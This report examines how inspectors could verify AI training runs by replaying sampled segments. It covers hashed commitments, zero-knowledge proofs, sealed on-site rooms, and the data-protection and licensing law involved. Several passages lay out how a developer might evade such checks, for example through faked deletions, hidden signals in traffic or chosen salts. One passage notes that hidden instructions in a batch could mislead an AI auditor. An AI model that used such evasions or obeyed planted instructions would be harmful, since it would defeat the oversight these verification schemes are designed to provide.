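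The inspector must choose segments only after the developer has trained on them and handed over the hashes. A developer that knew the choice in advance could cheat only in the other segments. Baker and colleagues also warn against letting the developer draw the sample, because it could keep making small changes to the data until the hashes produced the sample it wanted.

Letting owners store their own data could work well when a developer fine-tunes a model for one large customer. The customer often has reasons to keep its files, and the developer could delete its copy. But the customer would have to keep the exact version used in training, including any changes the developer made beforehand. If the customer lost or edited a file, the developer could fail an inspection through no fault of its own.

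### Replaying early and recording deletions

Waiting makes replay less reliable. Suppose people ask for the deletion of 1,000 documents scattered at random across the 1,000 segments. About 37% of the segments would remain intact:

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{1{,}000}\right)^{1{,}000} \approx 0.37$$

About 11 of the inspector's 29 segments would still be complete, which would lower the chance of catching the same fraud from 95% to about 69%. Deleting documents that the developer used several times would damage more segments.

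Inspectors could avoid much of this by replaying segments within a few weeks of training. The one-month limit for answering an erasure request would sometimes leave enough time, but a developer could not delay a deletion just to wait for the inspector. Relying on early replay may also leave an inspector who receives a tip-off a year later with no data to test.

If a deletion request covers a document in a segment that the inspector has not yet replayed, the developer could first rerun the segment and save checkpoints immediately before and after the step that used the document. The developer could then delete the document, and the inspector could still check 999 of the segment's 1,000 steps. Choi and colleagues suggest a similar method for saving computing power, in which the developer retrains a chosen segment and reports more closely spaced checkpoints. Rerunning the segment would use the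 document again, so it would be lawful only if the developer were still allowed to use the document at that point. The developer could not do this with illegal images.

The developer should also keep a deletion log, which could give each missing document's place in the batch, its original hash, the date of deletion and the legal reason. The EDPB describes it as good practice to use software that records each deletion automatically. The log need not be large. Abdullah X's record of the order and settings for the 2.8-billion-weight model was 4 megabytes, while one checkpoint was 11 gigabytes.

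The log itself could contain personal data. Abdullah X warns that keeping a document's identifier may conflict with a deletion policy if the identifier reveals who someone is, and suggests replacing it with a code that depends on a secret key. If the developer salted its hashes, it should delete the salt along with the document. The developer must also remove the document from its back-ups. The EDPB found that many organisations left back-ups out of their deletion procedures without giving a reason.

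### Stopping deletion from becoming an excuse

A dishonest developer could train on forbidden data and later claim that a privacy request had forced it to delete the data. Testing the finished model might not expose the lie. *Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?* (2026) compared models trained with and without a particular year of financial data, and in some cases their errors on that year's data were hard to tell apart. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) argues that an auditor has to check how a developer removed data, because the final weights are not enough.

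The simplest safeguard is to accept only deletions that the developer logged before the inspector chose the segments. Otherwise, the developer could wait for the choice and then find a reason to delete the segments it wanted to hide. Each log entry should correspond to a real request, court order or contract term. A privacy regulator could check some of the entries without giving names to the AI inspector. The regulator would need to contact some of the people concerned, because a developer could easily invent requests.

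Cankaya and colleagues propose checking whether a data centre reports an unusual number of hardware failures, since an operator could fake failures to send hidden signals. Inspectors could also check whether reported deletions cluster in particular segments of the data. If 100 deletions fell at random across 1,000 segments, the chance of any segment having five or more would be less than one in 10,000. A cluster could still have an innocent explanation, such as one person deleting a long series of posts that the developer had stored together. This check would also miss a developer that spread its false deletion claims evenly.

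The inspector can also learn from the size of the gap. If the log shows one missing document in a batch of 4,000, the inspector can leave its place empty, replay the step and check whether one document could plausibly account for the gap. A developer might try to fill the place with a harmless document that has a similar gradient. Suliman and colleagues found that existing methods of doing this usually left a gap much larger than hardware noise, although the gap was sometimes close to the noise when training used low-precision numbers.

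None of these checks can prove what a deleted document contained. The inspector should therefore count any segment it cannot replay as unverified, even if the data was deleted for a genuine reason, and report the unverified share of the run. If deletions affect 3% of segments, a dishonest developer could misreport the training in up to 3% of the run without being detected. An inspection agreement could cap the unverified share and require a developer who exceeds the cap to provide other evidence or retrain the model.

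The maximum would have to leave room for genuine requests, which could rise suddenly after a data leak or a public campaign. But developers that trained on data they had no right to use would probably have to delete the most, so a high maximum would give the most leeway to those that inspectors had most reason to check.

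## Whether hashed commitments avoid the conflicts

A developer could give the inspector a commitment to its training data during training, and show the data for a segment of the run only if the inspector later asks to check that segment. If the inspector selects 29 of 1,000 segments, the data for the other 97.1% stays private. How far this helps legally depends on what the commitment reveals before the developer opens it and what the law requires when the developer does.

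### How to commit to a dataset

The developer first picks a secret random salt for each document and hashes the two together:

$$c_j = H(s_j \,\|\, x_j)$$

Here $x_j$ is the document, $s_j$ its salt and $H$ the hash function, and the double bar means joining end to end. The developer then hashes these values in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root. For four documents:

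$$\text{root} = H\big(H(c_1 \,\|\, c_2)\,\|\,H(c_3 \,\|\, c_4)\big)$$

The inspector receives only the root, which is 32 bytes with a common hash function, regardless of the dataset's size. To open document 3, the developer supplies $x_3$, $s_3$, $c_4$ and $H(c_1 \,\|\, c_2)$. The inspector recomputes $c_3$, computes the hashes up the tree and checks that the result matches the root.

*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which proposes Merkle trees for valuing training data, notes that proving that one of $n$ documents belongs to the tree takes about $\log_2 n$ extra hashes. For a segment of 490,000 documents, that is 19 hashes, or 608 bytes. A document's position in the tree can also record its position in the training order, which a replay of training has to reproduce.

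The inspector must receive the root before choosing what to check. Nguyen and colleagues publish a root after each pass through the data, then pick segments to check using a random value generated afterwards, such as the hash of the next block on a blockchain.

### Hiding and binding

A good commitment is binding, meaning the developer cannot find two different documents that fit the same commitment. It is also hiding, meaning someone without the salt learns nothing about the document from the commitment.

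No commitment scheme can be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding, where "perfectly" means secure even against someone with unlimited computing power. A perfectly hiding commitment is consistent with every possible document, each with a suitable salt. A developer with unlimited computing power could therefore find a salt that fits a different document, and would not be bound to the original. If the commitment is perfectly binding, only one document fits, and an inspector with the same power could find it by trying every document and salt.

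A salted hash is perfect at neither but strong at both in practice. A Pedersen commitment, named after the cryptographer Torben Pedersen, is perfectly hiding:

$$C = g^{H(x)}\, h^{r}$$

The numbers $g$ and $h$ are public, the calculation takes place in a finite group of numbers, and $r$ is a fresh random number that serves as a salt. Because $h^r$ is equally likely to be any member of the group, $C$ is too, whatever the document contains. The commitment is binding only if the developer doesn't know which power of $g$ equals $h$. A large enough quantum computer could compute that power.

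That is probably the better compromise for inspections, because a commitment has to stay binding only until the inspector has finished checking, but it has to hide the data for as long as anyone keeps a copy of the commitment.

### When a plain hash gives the data away

Without a salt, anyone who can guess a document can confirm the guess. There are 10 billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, and one powerful graphics card can compute roughly 10 billion hashes of short inputs per second. Someone with the plain hash of a phone number can therefore try them all in about a second:

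$$\frac{10^{10}\ \text{numbers}}{10^{10}\ \text{hashes per second}} = 1\ \text{second}$$

Most training documents are longer and harder to guess, but an inspection could make guessing easy. Suppose an inspector's staff have a copy of a web page with one phone number masked, along with the plain hash of the original page. They can try each possible number in the gap until the hash matches. Hashing a 1,000-token page takes perhaps 70 times as long as hashing a phone number, so the search would take about a minute.

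Hashing a long document doesn't hide its presence in the training data from anyone who already has a copy. A newspaper could hash its own articles and look for matches in a developer's published list. A rival could use the same method to find out which archive the developer had secretly licensed. Even one extra space in the text would prevent a match, so the absence of a match would prove little.

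Publishing only the root reduces this risk, because the root depends on all the documents. But opening document 3 reveals $c_4$, and without a salt the inspector could then test guesses about document 4, which the developer never agreed to show.

A random salt of 128 bits prevents all of these attacks. Someone testing a single guess would have to combine it with every possible salt, which at the same speed would take

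$$\frac{2^{128}}{10^{10}} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{28}\ \text{seconds} \approx 10^{21}\ \text{years}$$

Each document needs its own salt. If the developer used one salt for the whole dataset, opening the first document would expose all the others to guessing. Separate salts take little storage, about 8 megabytes for a segment of 490,000 documents.

Salts create a problem for Choi and colleagues' scheme, which calculates the run's random seed from hashes of the data. A developer that chooses its own salts can keep changing them until it gets a seed, and therefore a data order, that it likes. The inspector could prevent this by contributing a random number to the seed after the developer has handed over the root.

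### What European regulators say about hashes

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), finalised in July, give the clearest official view of these techniques. A blockchain is a shared record that many parties store and nobody can easily edit. The guidelines are directly relevant if a developer publishes its roots on a blockchain, but relevant only by analogy if it sends them privately to an inspector.

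| What the developer records | Is it personal data while the original exists? | What remains after the developer deletes the secret? |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted document | Yes | Unreadable text, until someone breaks the encryption |
| Salted hash | Yes | A value nobody should be able to link to the document, if the hash function holds and the salt never leaked |
| Perfectly hiding commitment | The guidelines do not say | A "useless" value, if the developer also deletes the document |

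The EDPB adds that hashes without a salt or secret key are generally not enough to protect personal data on a public blockchain. It advises against recording personal data there even in encrypted or hashed form, because erasure requests are often difficult to honour. That warning does not cover commitments, which the EDPB lists among the better options when a record is necessary.

If someone asks a developer to erase document 3, the developer can delete $x_3$ and $s_3$ but leave $c_3$ in the tree. Inspectors can still check every other document against the original root. If $c_3$ is a perfectly hiding commitment, nobody can use it to recover or recognise what the document said. The developer can therefore comply without rewriting its records, although nobody can replay that segment exactly any more.

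None of this is official approval. The EDPB reports that some respondents to its consultation wanted it to recognise particular cryptographic methods as fully compliant, but it did not. The document and its salt also remain personal data for as long as the developer keeps them.

### Whether the inspector already holds personal data

The EDPB's guidelines treat a salted hash as personal data, but they don't discuss an inspector who has neither the document nor the salt. Under the Court of Justice's ruling in *EDPS v SRB*, the same data can be personal for one party and not for another, so the hashes might be anonymous data for an inspector who cannot identify anyone from them.

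An inspector's legal powers could change that. In its draft guidelines on anonymisation, the EDPB says that if the law gives someone a way to get additional information, that is a means they are reasonably likely to use. It relies on *Breyer* (2016), a case about the German government storing the internet addresses of visitors to its websites. Only the visitors' internet providers could link an address to a name. The Court of Justice held that the addresses could still be personal data for the government, because it could get the names through legal channels after a cyberattack.

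By the same reasoning, an AI regulator with the power to demand an opening may hold personal data as soon as it receives the hashes, even if it never uses that power. This is an inference, since neither the draft nor *Breyer* deals with commitments. Oddly, an inspector with strong legal powers would then be subject to the GDPR, while one relying on the developer's goodwill might not be.

The argument is much weaker if the inspector has no right to see the documents, for example because a statute lets it order a replay and learn whether the weights match but forbids it to obtain the text or salts. The EDPB's draft has a similar example, in which a media company gives a public authority information that only the company can link to individuals. The information can be anonymous for the authority because the law bars the authority from accessing the company's servers. A contractual ban would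 carry less weight.

A private auditor working as the developer's processor could not use this argument, because data that is personal for the developer is also personal for its processor.

Whether a hash is personal data also depends on whether it relates to a person. The hash of one person's medical page arguably does. The inspector can learn nothing about any individual document from the root of a hash tree covering 490,000 documents, and it would be a stretch to call that root personal data about everyone they mention. Giving the inspector only the root until the inspector chooses a segment is therefore safer than giving them every document's hash.

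Even if the hashes were personal data, sending them would be far easier to justify than sending the text, because they pose so little risk to individuals. But the rules on sensitive data and foreign transfers have no general exception for low risk, so a developer would still have to satisfy both sets of rules before sending the hashes to an inspector in Beijing.

### Copyright, contracts and export rules

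No court or regulator appears to have decided how the other rules apply to a hashed commitment to training data, so the following table is inferred from the rules' general terms.

| Rules | Sending a salted commitment | Opening a batch |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Probably not a copy of the work | Needs permission or an exception |
| Data licences and customer contracts | Usually allowed, unless the terms cover information derived from the data | Same limits as sharing the data directly |
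| US export controls | Probably reveals no controlled technology | May need a licence |
| US bulk-data rule | Unclear | Depends on the type of deal and the amount of data |
| China's Article 36 | May need approval | Needs approval if the inspector counts as a law enforcement body |

Copyright protects an author's expression. In *Infopaq*, the Court of Justice held that even an 11-word extract could be protected, but a 32-byte hash contains none of the work's expression. The developer does have to load the work into memory to hash it, but if it does this during training, when it is loading the work anyway, the hash should need little extra justification.

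Most contracts restrict sharing the data or giving others access to them, and sending a salted hash does neither. For example, PhysioNet's ban on sharing its hospital records should not prevent a developer from sending an inspector the root of a hash tree that includes some of those records. But a broadly worded confidentiality clause might cover anything derived from the data, or even the fact that the developer has them. An unsalted hash could easily breach a clause that covers that fact, because anyone with the same archive could hash it and check whether the developer used it.

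Hashed commitments are less likely to avoid the two national security rules. The US bulk-data rule applies to anonymised and encrypted data, so it could be read to cover hashes too, although a root would be useless for blackmail or tracking. China's Data Security Law defines data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise. Read literally, this includes a file of hashes, so a Chinese developer would be wise to ask before sending one to a US regulator.

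Copyright owners may see commitments differently from developers. A salted root prevents an author from checking whether a book is in the dataset, but it also stops the developer from replacing the dataset without detection before a trial. A US court could still order the developer to open the commitment.

### Checking batches during training

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) avoid having to open commitments later by replaying random steps during training. A program running beside the training software records a fingerprint of the weights before and after each step, along with a commitment to the batch. A random draw that depends on this record then determines whether the program immediately repeats the step. In their tests, it repeated 1% of steps. At that rate, if a repeat always exposes a false step, a developer that inserts $k$ false steps escapes detection with probability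 $0.99^k$, or about 5% for 299 false steps.

The developer does not have to store the batch for a later inspection or show it to an outsider. Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. On a model with 2.02 billion weights, it increased training time by up to 19% and memory use by up to 11%. These increases are modest, but leading models are far larger than the ones tested. The system also relies on a program that runs on the developer's own machines, and the faster version assumes the developer cannot tamper with the program's scrambled code.

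Each batch gets two kinds of hash. One is a secure hash with a secret key, which works much like a salted commitment. The other is a set of "rolling" hashes, one for every passage of a fixed length (32 tokens in the example code). Outsiders can use the rolling hashes to check whether a particular passage was in the training data.

This search feature conflicts with hiding. Outsiders can look up a passage only if they can compute its hash themselves, so the rolling hashes cannot depend on a secret salt. As the paper defines them, they are also surprisingly easy to reverse. If $t_r$ is the number standing for token $r$, the hash of the $L$ tokens starting there is

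$$F_r = t_r a^{L-1} + t_{r+1}a^{L-2} + \dots + t_{r+L-1} \pmod p$$

where $a$ and $p$ are fixed numbers that anyone searching must know. Multiplying one hash by $a$ and subtracting it from the next cancels every token except two:

$$F_{r+1} - aF_r = t_{r+L} - a^L t_r \pmod p$$

The models in the tests used about 100,000 different tokens. Someone with the hashes in order can try each possible value of $t_r$ and check whether the resulting $t_{r+L}$ is a valid token. If $p$ is very large, only one pair will fit in almost every case. Recovering a text of 2,048 tokens would take about 200 million simple calculations, which a laptop could do in seconds. The training record contains these hashes in order, so anyone receiving it should treat it as a copy of the text.

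The project's public website stores the hashes in a search index without their order, which blocks this shortcut. Guessing still works, though. Suppose someone knows the words leading up to a phone number in a document. They can guess the number's first token, look up the passage that ends there, and move on to the next token when they find a match. If the software splits ten digits into groups of three, three, three and one, this takes at most

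$$1{,}000 + 1{,}000 + 1{,}000 + 10 = 3{,}010$$

lookups instead of 10 billion. The index sometimes gives false matches, which would slow the search.

A compromise would be to compute the rolling hashes with a secret key and let a trusted body answer a limited number of searches. A publisher could then search for its own articles, but nobody could test thousands of guesses about a stranger. Someone would have to decide who may search, and the publisher would have to trust the answer.

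### Zero-knowledge proofs instead of opening

A zero-knowledge proof could let the developer show that it trained correctly on the committed data without revealing that data. The developer's computer turns the training calculation into a long list of equations and produces a proof that the developer has values satisfying all of them. The inspector can check the proof without seeing the values. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) introduced Kaizen, a system of this kind for models trained on a committed dataset.

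The difficulty is speed. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) compares recent systems, and *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure for Kaizen. The systems ran on different hardware, so their times are only roughly comparable.

| System | What it proves | Model | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One step of full training | VGG-11, a small image model | About 15 minutes |
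| VeriLoRA | One step of low-rank fine-tuning | 3 to 13 billion weights | 122 to 249 seconds |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One step of low-rank fine-tuning | Size not reported | 17 to 31 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | The finished model's score on chosen texts | 1.1 to 13 billion weights | 41 to 131 seconds, for the main operations |

Low-rank fine-tuning adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original model fixed, so it is much easier to prove than training a model from scratch. Even so, making VeriLoRA's proof takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. If full training had the same slowdown, proving 29 of 1,000 segments would take

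$$0.029 \times 1{,}000 = 29$$

times as much computing as the entire original run. Simply replaying those segments would take 2.9% as much as the run.

Memory is another constraint. Xia and colleagues found that proving one fine-tuning step on long inputs, for a model with 13 billion weights, needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte graphics card has. The proof took 327 seconds on the card's 80-gigabyte version.

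Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that a different design could be far cheaper. The developer would publish Merkle roots of the dataset before training and of intermediate results during it. If the inspector challenged a step, the developer would rerun it privately at normal speed and then prove that randomly chosen numbers in the result were correct. If at least 1% of the numbers were wrong, checking 4,605 of them would miss the error with a probability of about $10^{-20}$:

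$$0.99^{4605} \approx 10^{-20}$$

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the scheme, which nobody has built yet, would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, and that a working prototype is about three years away. They list 13 unsolved problems and consider the riskiest to be a proof of backpropagation, the calculation that produces the gradients. The developer would also have to keep the data so that it could rerun any challenged step.

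Some proofs of narrower claims could be usable sooner. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) records each document's source and licence in the Merkle tree, then proves that training followed a declared policy without revealing which documents it used. It can also release rough totals for restricted material, such as export-controlled data. But the proof would be only as reliable as the licence labels, which are often wrong.

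The method of Liang and colleagues needs no training data. The developer commits to the finished model's weights, the inspector chooses some texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. An unusually good score on one newspaper article would suggest that the model had memorised it. The method could help a publisher, but it does not show which data the developer used or whether the developer's account of training is true, so it cannot replace a replay.

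With a zero-knowledge proof of training, the developer would not have to disclose a batch but would still be using the documents to make the proof. That use would need a legal basis under the GDPR, and X's ban on training with its posts might apply to rerunning training for the proof. The EDPB accepts that such proofs can reduce risks if organisations test them carefully and combine them with other safeguards.

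### What happens when the inspector asks for a batch

Until full training proofs become practical, an inspector who has only a commitment cannot rerun any of the training. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed recording training in a hash tree, but the party checking the record still had to be given the training data on request. Shavit's later design also requires the data, but sends them only to the isolated chips that run the test.

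A commitment therefore delays disclosure and limits it to the segments the inspector chooses. For those segments, the legal position is much the same as it would be without a commitment. A developer can include PhysioNet records in a hashed commitment for years without breaching the licence, but the licence blocks the replay once the inspector selects a batch containing them.

The developer could at least warn the inspector about restricted material before the draw. It could commit to each document's licence separately from its text and open only the licence labels, so that both sides could see which segments contained such material. They could then arrange permissions in advance, but the draw should still include those segments.

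*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* tentatively favors rerunning sampled work in isolated rooms, with zero-knowledge proofs as "plan B" if they mature. Rerunning the work requires the developer to bring the actual documents into the room, so what the law allows depends largely on where the room is and who controls it.

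## Whether replay on the developer's premises avoids the conflicts

With in-place replay, a machine inside the developer's building repeats part of the training, and the inspector learns only an agreed result, such as whether the weights match. This avoids most of the problems with sending a batch abroad or to an outsider's servers, but it does not create a legal basis for using personal data again or widen what a licence allows. It also protects the data least after a failed check, because the inspector then has a good reason to want to read them.

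### One check from start to finish

The fullest design is in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working draft by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which asks readers to point out its mistakes. It assumes that two rival states want to check each other and trust none of each other's chips. Its worked example is a chatbot request, but a training batch would go through much the same steps:

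1. Network taps, which are simple devices on the cables into and out of the developer's servers, hash everything that passes. They cannot tell a training document from any other traffic.
2. The hashes leave the building on an optical fibre that splits in two, so the developer and the inspector receive the same ones. The developer recomputes them to make sure the taps have sent out nothing else.
3. The developer keeps the original data and lists which hashes belong to which files.
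4. The inspector later picks some hashes at random and sends its choice into a sealed room in the same building, over a link that carries signals only one way.
5. The developer feeds the matching data into the room. At least three computers there work separately: the developer trusts one, the inspector another and a third party the last. Each checks the data against the hashes and reruns the computation.
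6. If the computers agree, the result leaves the room and both sides see it. Normally it contains only the hashes that the inspector chose. If something is wrong, it can also point to the suspicious ones.

The inspector's computer can use fast AI chips that the inspector does not trust. A small, simple processor gives those chips the starting data but withholds the result the developer declared, so the chips can match it only by doing the computation.

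Training is harder to check this way than chatbot use. A few hundred chips can answer users' requests on their own, so taps around that group are enough. A training run may use a whole data centre, in which case the taps must surround all of it or capture the much faster traffic between its chips.

The sealed room would also have to be larger. The working paper suggests that three server racks might be enough. Replaying 1,000 steps of the smaller Olmo 3 model takes about $1.7 \times 10^{20}$ operations. If a server has eight Nvidia H100 chips, each managing a realistic $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, one such segment takes

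$$\frac{1.7 \times 10^{20}}{8 \times 4 \times 10^{14}} \approx 53{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 15 \text{ hours}$$

and 29 segments take 18 days. A model with 405 billion weights needs about 58 times as much computing for the same text. To finish in 18 days, each of the three computers would need more than 460 chips, which is a small data centre in itself.

### Where other designs put the data

Cankaya and colleagues' "secure gateway" sits where a data centre connects to the outside world. It hashes the traffic, rewrites spare fields and evens out the timing, so that the developer cannot hide messages in the fields or the timing. The inspector again receives only hashes. But when the inspector challenges a hash, the developer sends the data to a separate verification cluster, which the design leaves to others. If that cluster is in another building or country, the data leaves the developer's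 premises.

Baker and colleagues propose "trusted clusters", which could be on the developer's site or elsewhere. For a cluster elsewhere, the inspector supplies, guards and operates the chips. The developer controls the room around them, blocks radio signals and checks that nobody carries out a storage device. On the developer's site, both sides would have to make sure that the chips contain no hidden functions. That site is legally easier, but this check makes it technically harder unless each side can bring its own computer, as in the working paper.

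Hardware enclaves are meant to keep data secret even from a computer's owner. They could run checks on the developer's ordinary chips, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions are secure enough.

### What exists so far

Ansari rates physical inspection of data centres as currently deployable, though it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Visiting inspectors can confirm which machines are in a building, but not what data a model was trained on.

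Nobody appears to have built a complete system for in-place replay. Cankaya and colleagues simulated their gateway in software, where it ran at about 39 megabits per second. A single cable at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,600 times as much. They argue that faster versions of most of the parts already exist, but the whole device still needs testing in hardware.

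Two companies described pilots in 2026. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a system that uses network taps and recomputation on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The recomputation method, DiFR, checks a model's answers, not its training. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes two servers with eight H100 chips each. An independent team will try to defeat the checks under a plan that Lucid does not see beforehand, and the results will be public even if the checks fail. Lucid also has a one-cabinet site for testing power, network and physical checks, which it says is not a full training cluster.

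These are the companies' own accounts, and none describes replaying a segment of training. The pilots could show whether taps and sealed rooms work, but their published plans do not cover whether a developer may lawfully put licensed or personal data into a sealed room.

### Methods that need less data

*OVIG*, the replay test by Su and colleagues, greatly reduces what a developer must store. Before training, honest runs on different types of chip show how much gradients normally vary. The test records these differences at a range of percentiles and sets each limit at three times the recorded value. An inspector then replays a training interval and compares gradients at its end. Every percentile must be within its limit, so small differences elsewhere cannot mask a large change to a few weights.

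This lets the developer save checkpoints much less often. For a one-million-step run that adjusted 24.9 million weights of a four-billion-weight language model, saving every 2,000 steps instead of every step cut storage from 90.6 tebibytes to 46.5 gibibytes. Su and colleagues also simulated a cheat who tried to change 100 of the model's predictions while staying within the limits. With checkpoints every 2,000 steps, the cheat changed all 100 predictions under a test that compared weights, but none under *OVIG*.

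But this reduces the number of checkpoints needed, not the number of documents. If inspectors check 5% of the run, they replay 50,000 steps whether they choose 50,000 single steps or 25 intervals of 2,000. Each member of a five-member committee also repeats the work, so five computers need the batches. *OVIG* makes in-place replay take fewer resources and lets the inspector use a different type of chip from the developer's, but it leaves the privacy and licensing problems unchanged.

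Physical measurements need no documents. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measures the current flowing into an H200 chip to check what the operator says the chip is doing. Baker and colleagues consider broad power measurements useful for telling training from everyday use, but too coarse to verify most rules. Such measurements might give an inspector a reason to request a replay, but they could not identify the documents in a batch.

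### Three sites and four bodies of law

The table applies when the inspector comes from a foreign state or treaty body, no treaty or statute authorises the inspection, and only a pass-or-fail result leaves the room. All twelve entries are inferences from the general rules, because no court or regulator appears to have ruled on a replay.

| Rules | Developer's premises | Inspector's cluster abroad | Neutral country |
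|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | Needs a legal basis, but probably no foreign transfer | Needs a legal basis and a transfer route | Needs both, but some countries offer an easy route |
| Copyright | Strongest case for an exception | Weakest case | Depends on the country |
| Data licences and contracts | Solves most location problems, but not purpose limits | Often a breach | Depends on who runs the site |
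| Export rules | Probably no export under US law, but China may require approval | Likely to need a licence or approval | Easier for US developers than for Chinese ones |

Under data protection law, a replay on the developer's premises still uses personal data. But a result of "match" identifies nobody, so sending it abroad is probably not a transfer of personal data. Sending the training data to the inspector's own cluster would need a legal transfer route, which is hard to find when the inspector is a foreign state. If the cluster were in a neutral country, the requirements would depend on that country's status under EU law. For example, the EU has decided that Switzerland protects personal data adequately, so a developer could send a batch there without further safeguards.

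For copyright, the developer's premises are best because no outsider keeps a copy, although the working paper's three computers would each need a copy. The EU exception for temporary copies requires automatic deletion, and the working paper describes a way to prove deletion. The inspector or developer fills a computer's memory with random data, then asks for randomly chosen parts of it back. A computer that still held a novel would not have room for all the random data. Clearing working memory takes tens of minutes and clearing drives takes hours, though tests of the method are at an early stage.

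If the replay ran on the inspector's cluster, an outsider would hold complete copies, which makes both fair use and the EU exceptions harder to argue. The parties could choose a neutral country partly for its copyright law. Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 permits copying for computational data analysis, even by companies, and lets them supply the copies to someone else to verify the results. This exception requires lawful access to the original, so it would not cover pirated books.

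Licences that restrict where data may go cause few problems when the replay happens on the developer's premises, but those that restrict access might still block it, because one of the computers in the room belongs to the inspector. PhysioNet, which objects to users sending its records to ChatGPT, could also object to the inspector's sealed computer. The developer could reduce this risk by buying the computer before any data are loaded onto it and keeping it on the premises permanently.

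Replay on an inspector's cluster abroad would breach PhysioNet's access ban and the Linguistic Data Consortium's rule that data stay at listed sites. Replay at a neutral site would also breach the consortium's rule, unless the consortium agreed to list the site. If the developer ran the neutral site, replay there might satisfy the access terms of other licences.

If the replay runs on the developer's premises, a pass-or-fail result probably reveals no US-controlled technology, but Article 36 is broad enough that a Chinese developer should ask the Chinese authorities before releasing even that result to a foreign regulator. Sending the batch to the inspector's cluster would need a US licence if the batch contained controlled technology, and could need Chinese approval whatever it contained. If the replay runs in a neutral country, a US developer could use the exclusion for encrypted files,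 but a Chinese developer might still need approval to send data there for a foreign regulator to inspect.

The inspection equipment can also raise an export problem. An American inspector who wanted to install advanced AI chips in a Chinese data centre might need a US licence for them. The inspector could instead borrow the developer's chips and bring only the small processor that compares results. The inspector would first have to wipe the borrowed chips' memory so that they could not return a stored copy of the declared checkpoint.

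### What stays unresolved on site

Once replay on the developer's premises works, it will be harder to justify any other kind of replay as a legitimate interest, because releasing one word from a sealed room is less intrusive than sending out a batch of training data. But a voluntary replay of web text would still have no clear exception to the GDPR's ban on using sensitive data, even if nobody saw the text.

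Purpose limits in licences also apply inside the developer's building. X's ban on training large models with its posts, for example, applies wherever the training takes place. A developer with a broader licence has a better argument that replay is allowed. If it may train commercial models on a news archive, it can presumably rerun part of the training to find a fault, and an in-place replay for inspectors is much the same to the publisher. The publisher could reply that it never agreed to let the developer use the archive to satisfy a regulator.

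Staff with access to the room can create export problems even if the files never move. The working paper suggests that inspection teams include people of diverse backgrounds who watch each other. Because US military export rules count every citizenship a person has ever held, a mixed team could need permission for several countries. The simplest solution is to have no screens in the room, so staff see only racks and cables. Repairs would need more care, since a technician who opens a faulty computer may be able to read what is on it.

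### The inspector as a joint controller

A party can be a joint controller of personal data, and so share responsibility for it, without seeing any of it. In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), a German education company ran a Facebook page and received anonymous statistics about its visitors. The Court of Justice held that the company was a joint controller with Facebook, partly because it could choose which characteristics the statistics covered.

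An inspector who chooses the segments and the test but receives only a pass or fail is in a similar position, and is probably a joint controller of the replay, although this is an inference from a very different service. In *Fashion ID* (2019), the court limited a website operator's responsibility to the operations it had helped to decide on. An inspector should therefore share responsibility for the replay but not for the original training.

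Joint controllers must agree who will answer people's requests about their data and who will tell them how it is used, and anyone harmed can generally claim full compensation from either controller. A private auditor would need its own legal basis for processing the data and probably insurance. A foreign state might refuse the role or claim immunity from lawsuits, which could leave the developer to answer every claim.

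The inspector could reduce its role by giving up some discretion. If a statute or treaty fixed the test and a public random number determined the segments, the inspector would decide very little. But the inspector could then no longer pick a segment because it looked suspicious. An EU statute could avoid this trade-off by assigning responsibility for each part of the replay.

### Reading the batch or seeing only the result

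The on-site results in the table depend on the inspector seeing only a pass or fail. If a foreign inspector reads the batch on a screen in the developer's building, the developer has disclosed personal data to an outsider, probably broken its confidentiality clauses and perhaps exported the data. The copyright result changes least, because reading a work does not infringe its copyright.

The inspector also learns less from a pass or fail result. A pass can confirm that the developer trained on the data it declared, but not that the data were lawful or safe, so a developer that honestly declared a batch full of pirated novels would pass.

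Software could read the data for the inspector. The working paper mentions an AI auditor that examines private files and can answer only true, false, unsure or error. An inspector could ask, for example, whether a batch contained instructions for making a pathogen, without seeing any of the text. Baker and colleagues point out that the parties can wipe an AI auditor's memory, unlike a person's, but are unsure when such auditors will be reliable enough. A document in the batch might also contain hidden instructions that mislead the auditor. With four options, each answer can carry two bits of information, so 1,000 questions could leak 250 bytes, enough for someone's name and address, unless the parties limit the number and type of questions.

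### What happens after a failed check

In the working paper, a check can fail in three ways. The developer may be unable to produce data that match a hash, which counts as an outright failure. The rerun may give a different answer from the declared one, because of a false declaration or a technical fault. Or the three computers may disagree, in which case no result leaves the room. The last two lead to an investigation, which the paper leaves for others to define.

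Honest developers will sometimes face one. In tests that reused *OVIG*'s limits under different settings, Su and colleagues found that the test wrongly rejected 0.055% of honest intervals on average and 1.1% in the worst case. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 29 intervals is between

$$1-(1-0.00055)^{29} \approx 1.6\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1-(1-0.011)^{29} \approx 27\%$$

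A rule that let the inspector read the data after any failure would therefore expose some honest developers' data. It would also give a dishonest inspector a reason to make checks fail, and the inspector could do so easily because one of the computers is the inspector's own.

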